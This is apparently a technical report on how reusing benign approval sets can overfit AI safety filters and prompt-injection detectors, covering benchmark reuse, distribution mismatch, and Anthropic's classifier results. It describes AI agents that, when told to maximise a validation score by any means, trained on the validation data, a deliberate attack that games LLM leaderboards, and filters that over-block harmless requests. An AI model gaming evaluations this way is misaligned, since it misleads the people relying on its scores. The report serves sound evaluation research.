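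The dev split works like a reused approval set because the same prompts are used to judge every round. The improvement mostly held up on new prompts. Between the original and final versions, benign refusals fell from 33.3% to 26.7% on the dev split and from 28.8% to 23.4% on test prompts that the loop never used. However, the test sets were small, and the system had little opportunity to overfit because only two changes were accepted.

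Ming and colleagues point out that an attack in a new form matches none of the rules such a system has collected. A harmless request in a new form likewise matches none of the exceptions, so the filter may block it.

### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning has the most capacity to fit particular requests. The developer adds wrongly blocked requests, or similar ones, to the training data as benign examples, and training adjusts the filter's weights until it allows them. The filter may have learned to distinguish mentioning a dangerous topic from intending harm, or only to recognise a particular style of sentence.

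Much of the evidence comes from detectors of prompt injection. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that these detectors often blocked harmless text because it contained words such as "ignore", and they built NotInject to measure the problem. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in benign text, and narrowed the list with a language model and three human raters. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts around these words, 113 each with one, two and three of them. Meta's PromptGuard allowed fewer than 1% of the prompts, while ProtectAI's detector, the best open one at the time, allowed 56.6%.

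Li and Liu didn't train their detector on NotInject, because that would have made the test unfair. Instead, they gave the detector every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time, and collected those it flagged as attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector on them. Like the texts in NotInject, each contained one, two or three suspicious words, so the training data resembled the test even though it didn't repeat it.

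Hashmi and colleagues later added some of NotInject's prompts to their detector's training data, and the detector's false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 65.2% to 0.6%. A language model wrote all of NotInject's prompts following a fixed procedure, so a low rate on them is weak evidence that the detector would rarely flag harmless requests from other sources.

*PIDS-Bench* tests this more directly by adding 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data of two detectors, then measuring false positives on 600 prompts written in a similar style and 872 prompts about similar topics from public collections. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data. The table also shows results for InjecGuard with and without its 1,000 extra texts.

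| Detector | False positives on prompts like the added ones | False positives on other benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard, from Li and Liu | 35.7% → 12.7% | 18.6% → 14.3% |
| DeBERTa, in *PIDS-Bench* | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, in *PIDS-Bench* | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

For the DeBERTa detector, the fix worked almost perfectly on one kind of prompt but had no clear effect on the other. The rate on public prompts showed no downward trend as the number of added prompts rose from 100 to 419. The team didn't test whether training examples from the public collections would have worked better.

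This failure is a distribution mismatch, not adaptive overfitting. The detector did well on new prompts in the style of its training examples, so a fresh approval set in that style would have produced the same reassuring result. Fine-tuning a filter on the blocked requests themselves can cause both problems. The filter may memorise those requests, and anything else it learns may apply only to requests in the same style.

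*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a related risk in language models fine-tuned to resist injected instructions. The training data mostly cover security and conflicting instructions. A model that overfits to those topics may cut short its reasoning on harmless questions about unfamiliar subjects.

Reviewers have to test for an exception because they can't see it in the filter's weights. If the filter allows a previously blocked request but still blocks close paraphrases of it, it has probably memorised the wording. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for each source of prompts can reveal a fix that works only for one style. Reviewers also need to check the training data for reworded copies of the approval requests, which a search for exact matches would miss. To prevent this kind of leak, *PIDS-Bench* keeps all paraphrases of a prompt together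 when splitting the data into training and test sets.

### How an exception can lower detection

A filter often blocks benign requests because they resemble harmful ones. An exception broad enough to help other users with similar requests may therefore also let some harmful requests through. Suppose a filter catches 93% of harmful requests, and its new exceptions cover 5% of the ones it used to catch. Its detection rate falls to 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88%, which is below the required 90%. The approval gate can detect this drop only if its collection of harmful requests includes enough of the kind that the exceptions cover.

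This loss is avoidable. Li and Liu's extra training texts raised the detection rate from 76.0% to 77.4%. An older method of discouraging reliance on single words achieved nearly the same accuracy on NotInject, but it lowered detection by 10.4 percentage points. Pal and colleagues find and resolve overlaps between their filter's lists of allowed and forbidden requests, because conflicting entries make its verdicts less certain.

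Khan and colleagues saw signs of reduced safety when they moved their system to a second model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time without the system, 5.3% with its original version and 10.7% with the version that had learned to refuse less. The increase was not statistically significant. But this model had refused none of the benign prompts to begin with, so there were no false positives for the new instructions to remove. They concluded that instructions meant to reduce unnecessary refusals "behave as permissions".

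Khan and colleagues then restricted the more permissive instructions to requests in which an automatic screen found no sign of harm, and rejected any change that increased harm on either model. The instructions helped legitimate users. In later tests on four models, removing or rewording them raised refusals of benign tool-using tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points and did not significantly change unsafe answers. But a harmful request that the screen misses also gets these instructions. The researchers wrote that, without human review, they would not release one of the instructions their tests had accepted.

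## What test-set reuse has done to machine-learning benchmarks, and whether filters are different

In theory, reusing a test set can badly distort the results. Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, but when some of them checked the best-known ones against new data, the models that had led on the old sets mostly still led on the new ones. This should reassure a developer who reuses an approval set only if the reasons it happened also apply to safety filters.

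### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been in heavy use for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, they took 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. They followed the original labelling instructions, then ran a wide range of published classifiers on the old and new sets.

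Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. But the ranking barely changed, and the better models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. If later models had been ahead because they fit the old test images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

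Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. All the images were correctly labeled, but the versions differed in how often crowd workers had picked the images as examples of their class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched it and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most frequently picked images. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't rule out that reuse raised every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the ranking.

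An approval gate depends on the size of the error as well as the ranking. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. Someone choosing between models would still have picked the right one. A gate that required an error rate below 2% would have approved the model, even though its error rate on the new images was more than twice that limit.

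### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, divides each test set into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition. Their scores on the private part decide the winner and stay hidden until the end. The division is usually random, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably been fitted to it. This comparison is cleaner than one between an original test set and a rebuilt one, which may differ in difficulty.

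Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at 34 scored on accuracy. In most of them, average public and private accuracy differed by less than two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, had about 249,000 examples in each part and showed little sign of overfitting, even among its top entries. In another large competition, the top 10% of entries scored about one point lower on the private part.

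Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data randomly. Three others had 90, 100 or 209 examples in one of the two parts, and the fifth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues didn't count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, because scores on such small sets are noisy. They suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against it.

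The Kaggle study deliberately didn't examine changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that they were "deeply surprised" by how little harm reuse had done. They cite the Kaggle study as evidence that rankings held up, although it compared scores.

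### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each run they trained one architecture with 30 random settings of values such as the learning rate. They picked the setting that did best on a validation set and, separately, the one that did best on the test set. The table shows how much higher the setting picked on the test set scored on that same test set.

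| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Gain from tuning on the test set, in percentage points (range over eight architectures) | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | none |
| CoLA (grammar) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | one neighbouring pair |
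| MNIST-1D (signals) | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | none |
| RTE (logical entailment) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | none |

The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but in 35 of them it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. It was also spurious. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the two ways of choosing models gave practically the same accuracy, 86.16% and 86.12%.

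If the 30 CIFAR-10 settings had been equally good and had made independent errors, luck alone would have raised the winner's score by about 0.46 points, but the actual average gain was 0.12. One reason for the smaller gain is that some settings were better than others, so both methods chose the same one in nearly half the runs.

This experiment covers only part of what happens to an approval set. The 30 settings were random and didn't depend on earlier results, so the gain comes from choosing the best of several candidates. The researchers point out that methods which learn from earlier results could overfit more.

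### Research agents that learn from earlier results

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied an adaptive search. They had an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, improve a model over many rounds. After each round the agent was told the model's score on a validation set but couldn't see the examples. The eight tasks included image classification, language modelling and predicting which of two answers people prefer. Validation scores stayed close to scores on a separate held-out set throughout.

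To find out how much the agent's best models depended on the validation set, the researchers had another agent summarise the method behind each new best model in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, it scored within 5% of the original or better. Without a summary, a fresh agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

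The agents overfitted when the researchers encouraged them to. In a second experiment, the researchers let the agents read the validation examples and their labels, and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks, the researchers also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 examples. On every task, agents began training on the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. A fresh agent with a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

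That experiment changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But the agents could train on the validation examples only because they could read them. Filter developers usually have better intentions, but they do much the same thing when they read the blocked requests and add them to the training data.

### Do similar errors protect filters?

None of these studies tested a safety filter. What follows about filters is therefore mostly inference from how approval sets work.

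One explanation for the mild overfitting is that models trained for the same task make similar mistakes, so testing a hundred of them is more like testing a few. Mania and colleagues, who measured this similarity on ImageNet, add that a test set can also be reused more when the models are more accurate. They leave open whether classifiers for other kinds of data are as similar.

Successive versions of one filter are probably very similar too, so it is less likely that one of them passes by luck, as in the earlier example where 20 candidates mostly blocked the same requests.

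Similarity between versions gives no such protection when the developer writes exceptions for the blocked requests. In the earlier example, 20 exceptions took the measured false-positive rate from 2% to zero, but the versions before and after still agree on 98% of the set. A difference of that size would hardly matter between two image classifiers with error rates around 25%.

### Does the number of classes matter?

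Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that tests with many classes are harder to overfit, as Bertran and colleagues recount in their review of earlier work. Intuitively, someone who learns that a guess was wrong on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, still has 999 possible answers. A safety filter has only two verdicts, so learning that a guess was wrong reveals the right answer.

This suggests that filters are at greater risk, and it applies most directly to a mixed set of harmful and benign requests whose labels are hidden. An approval set contains only benign requests, so the developer already knows that the right verdict is always "allow", and the only secret is which requests are in the set. Kaggle contestants receive the test inputs without their labels, whereas a filter developer who sees the blocked requests has both the inputs and the right answers.

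A developer who can't see the requests could still reach a false-positive rate of zero by allowing everything, but the gate's detection requirement prevents that. The requirement also means the developer has to find out which benign requests can safely stay blocked, and the results on the approval set help with this however many classes there are.

### How much of the feedback do developers use?

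Another explanation is that researchers ignore most of the information they could get from a test set. Blum and Hardt suggested in 2015 that people mainly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, much as they would if a leaderboard published only those. Zrnic and Hardt proposed in 2019 that people also give more weight to recent results and stay close to their starting point. Either habit would limit how much a test set can influence later models.

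Bertran and colleagues found some support for this. On all eight tasks, an agent told only whether each model beat the previous best did as well on held-out data as an agent that saw the numerical scores. On the five classification tasks, the accuracy of the first agent's models differed by at most 1.9 points between validation and held-out data. A developer who receives only a verdict from the gate might likewise make good progress without fitting the set closely, though the validation sets in this experiment had at least 5,000 examples.

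The explanation is weaker when there are several ways to be best. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) considered benchmarks that report results on several criteria, such as different tasks, and let users weight them as they like. A new model can be the best under some weighting without having the best overall score, so more submissions produce useful feedback. In the worst case, the test-set size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions for a single ranking, but it can grow with the square root when there are many criteria. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. The number of criteria needed for square-root growth is only proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

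They tested this with a deliberate attack on four public language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attack worked in three steps:

1. Choose two language models that are good at different things.
2. Submit thousands of routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models at random. Keep those that the published results show to be good.
3. Build a final router that sends each prompt to whichever model the majority of the kept routers chose.

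Allouah and Duchi gave the attacker one of two kinds of feedback. In one, the benchmark published the overall score of each router that set a new record. In the other, it published a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. They counted how often the final router ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data.

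| Benchmark | False winners with overall scores | False winners with scores for each task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out data. These figures come from attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. According to the paper, it is still unclear how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

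A gate that reports only an overall false-positive rate resembles a leaderboard with a single score, while one that also reports separate rates for medical questions, programming, fiction and each supported language resembles a leaderboard with several. Developers have good reasons to want the separate rates, because an average can hide the fact that a filter blocks most questions on one subject. But each separate rate is based on fewer requests than the overall rate, and gives developers another way to adjust the filter to the particular requests in the set.

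Filter developers can also read the messages their filter misjudged, as Pal and colleagues did at Uber. This is the biggest difference between filter development and the benchmarks in these studies, and it removes most of the protection against overfitting that developers get from responding only to clear improvements.

### Can a short description capture the change?

Bertran and colleagues favour an explanation that Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021. Successful methods in machine learning can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. An expert who has never seen the test set could follow the list and get the same result. A short list can hold little information about particular test examples, so a method described by one can't be badly overfitted.

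Some changes to a filter are this simple, such as "lower the threshold to 0.8" or "allow questions about medicines unless they mention harming someone". A colleague who had never seen the approval set could make either change from its description and should get a similar false-positive rate. A list of 20 exceptions for 20 blocked requests needs a longer description, most of which comes from the approval set. Fine-tuned weights need a longer one still, although the developer may be able to summarise how the training data were made.

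A developer could test a filter in the same way. Someone who has not seen the approval set, or a fresh AI agent, would try to rebuild the new filter from the previous version, the ordinary training data and a brief summary of the changes. If the rebuilt filter blocks many more of the approval requests than the developer's does, the developer's filter probably depends on details of the approval set.

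This test would be less reliable for filters than for image classifiers, because a filter can consist of text and its summary might include some of the exceptions. A 32-token summary has room for about ten three-token phrases, which could cover half of the 20 blocked requests. The mathematical guarantee doesn't help much either. For such a summary, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 test requests, the bound that Bertran and colleagues use allows an error of about 44 percentage points. They call the bound loose and rely on the experimental results instead.

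### Rare errors and a fixed limit

Even mild overfitting can matter when the permitted error rate is very low. The standard error of a measured rate p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p) / n). For an image classifier with a 6% error rate on 11,040 test images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, this is about 0.23 percentage points, or about 4% of the error rate. For a filter that blocks 0.5% of 1,000 benign requests, it is about 0.22 points, or about 45% of the false-positive rate.

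Choosing between filters might make the measured rate too low by the same 0.12 percentage points that Fregonara and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If so, a filter with a measured rate of 0.5% would have a true rate of about 0.62%, almost a quarter above the limit. On ten million benign requests a day, it would wrongly block 12,000 more than the developer expects. This estimate assumes that versions of a filter differ from one another about as much as those classifiers did, which nobody in these studies measured.

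As Mania and colleagues say, more accurate models allow more reuse if the aim is to keep the absolute error below a fixed size. But approval limits usually become stricter as filters improve. If the limit falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, the standard error on the same 1,000 requests falls to about 0.07 percentage points, which is larger than the new limit.

Test-set reuse can also leave a ranking correct while letting a filter pass a fixed limit it should fail. If reuse makes ten filters all look 0.3 percentage points better than they are, the best one still ranks first. But a filter that truly blocks 0.7% of benign requests appears to block only 0.4%, and passes. The reassuring evidence from benchmarks is strongest for rankings, and an approval gate ranks filters only if the developer also uses it to choose among those that pass.

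Many benign sets are also much smaller than the test sets that stayed reliable despite reuse. XSTest and the benign set in *COGNIT-Guard* each have 250 benign items or fewer, which makes them close in size to the test sets in the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues treated as outliers.

Sculley and colleagues argue that the main problem for generative models is now leakage, in which test examples or close copies of them reach the training data, rather than repeated testing. They recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model. By that standard, every XSTest prompt has leaked. A filter built on a recent language model might allow these prompts because they were in the model's training data, even if the filter's developer runs the test only once.

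### When reuse is less of a problem

Reusing an approval set is safer if the set is large. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of benign requests, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.07 percentage points with 10,000 independent requests and 0.22 with 1,000. A larger set also makes it harder to fix every mistake by hand. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of 10,000 requests makes 200 mistakes, and a developer who reads them will probably look for common causes instead of writing 200 exceptions. Fine-tuning removes this difficulty, because adding 200 examples to the training data takes little effort.

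The risk is also smaller if the developer adjusts only one threshold. By the earlier calculation, the true rate would then be only slightly above the limit on average, while a filter with hundreds of exceptions could exceed it by much more. The threshold result is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on a comparison with benchmarks.

Limiting the number of rounds also helps, particularly if the developer sees only the verdict. Khan and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a filter. Their system accepted only two changes, and most of the reduction in benign refusals carried over to prompts it had never used. But running few tests doesn't guarantee a small error. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, trying about three settings was enough to produce a statistically significant gain on four of the five benchmarks. CIFAR-10, which had by far the largest test set, required about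 13 settings.

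## Telling overfitting apart from a benign set that does not match real traffic

Suppose a filter blocked 0.1% of the benign requests in its approval set (10 of 10,000), but blocks 0.8% of the benign requests that users send after release. The developer may have fitted the filter to the approval set over many rounds of adjustment, or the set may never have resembled what users send.

The two problems need different fixes. A new sample from the same source will give an accurate rate if the filter was overfitted to the old set through reuse. If the source doesn't resemble real traffic, a new sample will give the same misleading 0.1%, and the developer has to collect requests from somewhere else.

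### Three parts of the gap

Let m be the measured rate on the approval set, p_source the true rate over the population that the set came from, and p_live the true rate over the benign requests in real traffic. Then

p_live − m = (p_live − p_source) + (p_source − m)

The first bracket is the distribution mismatch. It doesn't depend on which requests happened to be in the set or how often the developer used them. It can be negative, and usually is for a set like XSTest.

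The second bracket combines sampling error with the effects of reuse. If nobody has fitted the filter to the set, only sampling error remains. Sampling error averages zero over all the sets the developer could have drawn. For a true rate of 0.3% and 10,000 requests, its typical size is about 0.055 percentage points. Reuse pushes the bracket's average above zero. You can't tell from a single measured rate how much of the bracket comes from sampling error and how much from reuse.

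### Scoring the same filter three times

To tell overfitting from mismatch, the developer can freeze the final filter and score it on the old approval set, a new sample from the same source, and benign requests from live traffic. The old set and the new sample come from the same population, so mismatch can't explain a difference between their scores. If the scores on the new sample and the live requests differ, the cause isn't overfitting to the old set, because nobody used either one to build the filter. Sampling error affects all three scores, but its likely size is easy to calculate.

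Suppose the filter blocks 10 of 10,000 requests in the old set and 30 of 10,000 in the new sample. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000 + 0.003 × 0.997 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00063

The standard error is 0.063 percentage points, so the difference is about 3.2 standard errors. The filter blocked only 40 requests, so a direct count is a useful check. If the filter treated the two sets alike, each block would be equally likely to fall in either, like a coin flip. The chance of 10 or fewer heads in 40 flips is about 1 in 900.

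The developer may also have tried several versions and picked the one that did best on the old set by chance. If 20 unrelated versions each had a true rate of 0.3%, the best would block about 20 requests in the old set. The chance that any would block 10 or fewer is about 0.04%. Selection could therefore explain part of the difference, but the developer has probably also adapted the filter to the set.

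The sets have to be large for this to work. With 1,000 requests in each, the same rates would mean one block in the old set and three in the new sample. A split at least that favourable to the old set would happen by chance 31% of the time.

Suppose the filter blocks 80 of 10,000 benign live requests. That rate is 0.5 percentage points higher than in the new sample, a difference of about 4.8 standard errors. Of the total gap of 0.7 points, about 0.2 comes from reuse and luck, and about 0.5 from mismatch. A new approval set from the old source would therefore correct less than a third of the error.

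The table shows how to read some possible results, in blocks per 10,000 requests.

| Old approval set | New sample, same source | Benign live requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 11 | No sign of either fault |
| 10 | 30 | 31 | Overfitting |
| 10 | 12 | 80 | Distribution mismatch |
| 10 | 30 | 80 | Both |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | Overfitting, offset by a source that is harder than live traffic |

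In the last row, the approval set gives the right rate by coincidence. A developer who compared only that set with live traffic would find nothing wrong and might keep trusting it, even though it no longer measures the rate reliably.

### What the comparison depends on

Drawing a second sample from the same source is hard. The team that rebuilt the ImageNet test set followed the original instructions and still got images that were probably harder. Requests collected a few months after the originals may cover new topics, in which case the difference between the filter's results on the two samples would reflect both the effect of reusing the first sample and the change in traffic. Setting aside a random part of the original collection before the first test avoids this problem.

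A developer who set no requests aside can use the first candidate filter as a control. That filter didn't depend on the approval set, so a clear difference between its block rates on the old set and the new sample must come from the samples. If it blocks 200 requests in the old set and 600 in the new sample, the new sample is about three times as hard, which is enough to explain why the final filter went from 10 blocks to 30. If it blocks 200 and 205, the samples are about equally hard, and the final filter's extra blocks are probably due to reuse of the approval set.

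Khan and colleagues' self-revising system allows this comparison. The unused prompts were somewhat easier than the reused ones for its original version. Between the original and final versions, benign refusals fell by 6.6 points on the reused prompts and 5.4 points on the unused ones. The 1.2-point difference is a rough estimate of the overfitting, but in sets that small it could easily be chance.

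The developer also needs to label all three sets by the same rules. Suppose the people who built the approval set left out borderline requests, but the people reviewing live traffic label them harmless. The filter will then look worse on live traffic even if users send the same kinds of request found in the original source.

Leakage can also make the comparison unreliable when the benign set comes from a public collection. If the filter's underlying language model was trained on the whole collection, the filter would do well on both the old set and the new sample, and the developer would miss the memorisation.

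### Leaving out a whole dataset

Mismatch can be large even when nobody reuses a test set. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts and trained a simple detector on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. He tested it in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, he split the prompts into five parts and tested each part with a detector trained on the other four, so the detector had seen examples from every dataset in the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he trained the detector on all the datasets except one and tested it on that one.

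Fomin compared the results by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on a dataset that was not in its training data, so it put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 8.8% in the second. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

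The results for benign prompts are closer to what an approval gate measures. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of 4,000 Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of 10,000 when Fomin left Enron out. Across the five datasets that contained only benign prompts, the false-positive rate on the dataset left out of training ranged from 0.4% for Dolly, which contains general questions and instructions, to 17.4% for Enron.

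One possible reason is that the detector partly learned to recognise datasets. Most of them contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so identifying a prompt's dataset was usually enough to classify it correctly. Fomin showed that this information was available by training another classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using features extracted from them.

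Fomin doesn't claim that this recognition caused the fall in AUC. He identified 14 influential features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. When he instead removed the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on missing datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random parts had almost no effect. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which would make them hard to separate. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

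Adaptive reuse can't explain these results, because nobody rewrote the detector in response to its mistakes on a test set. For some of the language models, Fomin read activations from the layer that did best on missing datasets, but that choice would make the gap look smaller.

Six of the datasets also came with official test portions, which serve as new samples from the same sources. The detector's AUC on them was 0.997, about the same as in cross-validation. A developer who trained the detector on Enron emails and tested it once on unused Enron emails before approving it would have measured a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. The rate on emails from a different company could still have been many times higher.

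A filter's false-positive rate can differ between benign datasets even if the filter wasn't trained on any of them. Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts directly, and tried several wordings of the instructions. When the instructions told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% of the attacks hidden in outside data, but it also wrongly flagged 40.6% of the benign prompts in OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions, and 91.1% of the harmless emails in another dataset.

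Testing a detector on a dataset left out of its training differs from testing it on live traffic. Fomin points out that this method understates overfitting if the datasets were built in similar ways. If the datasets don't resemble real traffic, the detector can look either better or worse than it would be in use.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published results on both public benign sets and live traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that blocks information about chemical weapons. Its training data included benign text that Anthropic collected from contractors, because the company didn't use production data for this purpose.

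The team set the thresholds on WildChat and OR-Bench, looking for the highest detection rate that kept false positives within three limits:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with the unguarded model, on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a total of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat requests
- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench

They then ran the filter on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The paper shows the 95% error bars only in a chart, but treating the 19 extra refusals as a simple count gives an interval of about 0.23 to 0.59 points. The size of the increase is therefore very uncertain, even when measured on real traffic.

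The increase on live traffic was close to what the limit for longer WildChat conversations allowed, so the public set doesn't seem to have been badly misleading on average. But on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the same filter blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused, about nine times the average increase on Claude.ai. It also wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general academic test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one.

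Suppose a filter blocks 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.3% of all other benign requests. An approval set with too few chemistry questions would make this filter look better than it is. If 1% of the approval set is about chemistry, the expected block rate on that set is 0.33%. If chemistry makes up 10% of benign live traffic, perhaps because many users are students, the block rate on that traffic is 0.61%. A developer who knows the two proportions can correct for this by giving the chemistry questions more weight.

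Reweighting fails when questions within a topic differ too much. MMLU and GPQA both contain chemistry questions, but the false-positive rate was 17 times as high on GPQA. Giving MMLU's questions more weight would not have shown how the filter treats advanced questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers usually produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, and concluded that smaller ones lacked the expertise to judge technical content.

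The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, allows a more direct comparison of a public set with live traffic. The team set the thresholds of two designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. The first design, which had separate filters for requests and answers, refused 0.073% of production traffic. The second, which evaluated each answer together with its request, refused 0.038%.

Both live rates were below 0.1%, so the mismatch seems to have helped the developers. Some of the refused WildChat conversations may also have been harmful. But the live rates differed by almost a factor of two, even though the WildChat rates had been deliberately matched. A developer who saw only the WildChat rates could not have told which design would disturb users less.

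Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper gives neither the number of queries nor a confidence interval. The 95% interval would be about 0.046% to 0.054% with a million queries, and about 0.02% to 0.12% with 10,000. A month of traffic to a popular model is probably large enough to make sampling error negligible.

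In a summary of the paper, Anthropic called this a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts refusals among all queries. Some of the refused queries were probably harmful, so the false-positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. For example, if one query in 5,000 were harmful and the filter refused 90% of the harmful queries, correct refusals would make up 0.018 of the 0.05 percentage points, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.032%.

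The same summary describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, the drop is only about 32% when compared with the successor paper's own version of the older two-filter design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The original system covered different topics, and its developers set its thresholds under looser limits. Much of the 87% drop may therefore come from these differences rather than from a better filter.

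None of these results shows whether repeated use of WildChat made the filters look better than they were. Reuse would lower the WildChat rate relative to live traffic, but a mismatch between the two could raise it and hide the effect. Anthropic could check by running the finished filters on WildChat conversations it had not used before. The collection contains about a million, enough for many fresh samples of 10,000.

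### The filters on Claude Fable 5

A filter can also block many harmless requests because its developer intends it to. The new filters on Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI development.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's filters block some probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also warned that a retrained cybersecurity filter, introduced when the model returned to general use in July, would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that customers gave the company feedback about the safeguards, price and data retention.

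Anthropic accepted false positives in biology to release the model sooner for other uses, so frequent blocks on harmless biology requests are not evidence of overfitting. An overfitted filter has a low false-positive rate on its approval set and a higher rate on new requests from the same source, while a deliberately cautious filter should have a high rate on both.

Anthropic's figure for how often the filters fired at launch, in under 5% of sessions, includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a filter, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests. With 200 requests per session, as might happen in a long coding task, it would be about 0.026%. In practice, blocks probably cluster in sessions on particular subjects, so the share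 of requests could be higher than this.

An average over all sessions is also a poor measure of how the filter affects a user whose work falls within a filtered subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low refusal rates on benign prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. A biology student could have had almost every question diverted to the weaker model without affecting those results, because they measure something else.

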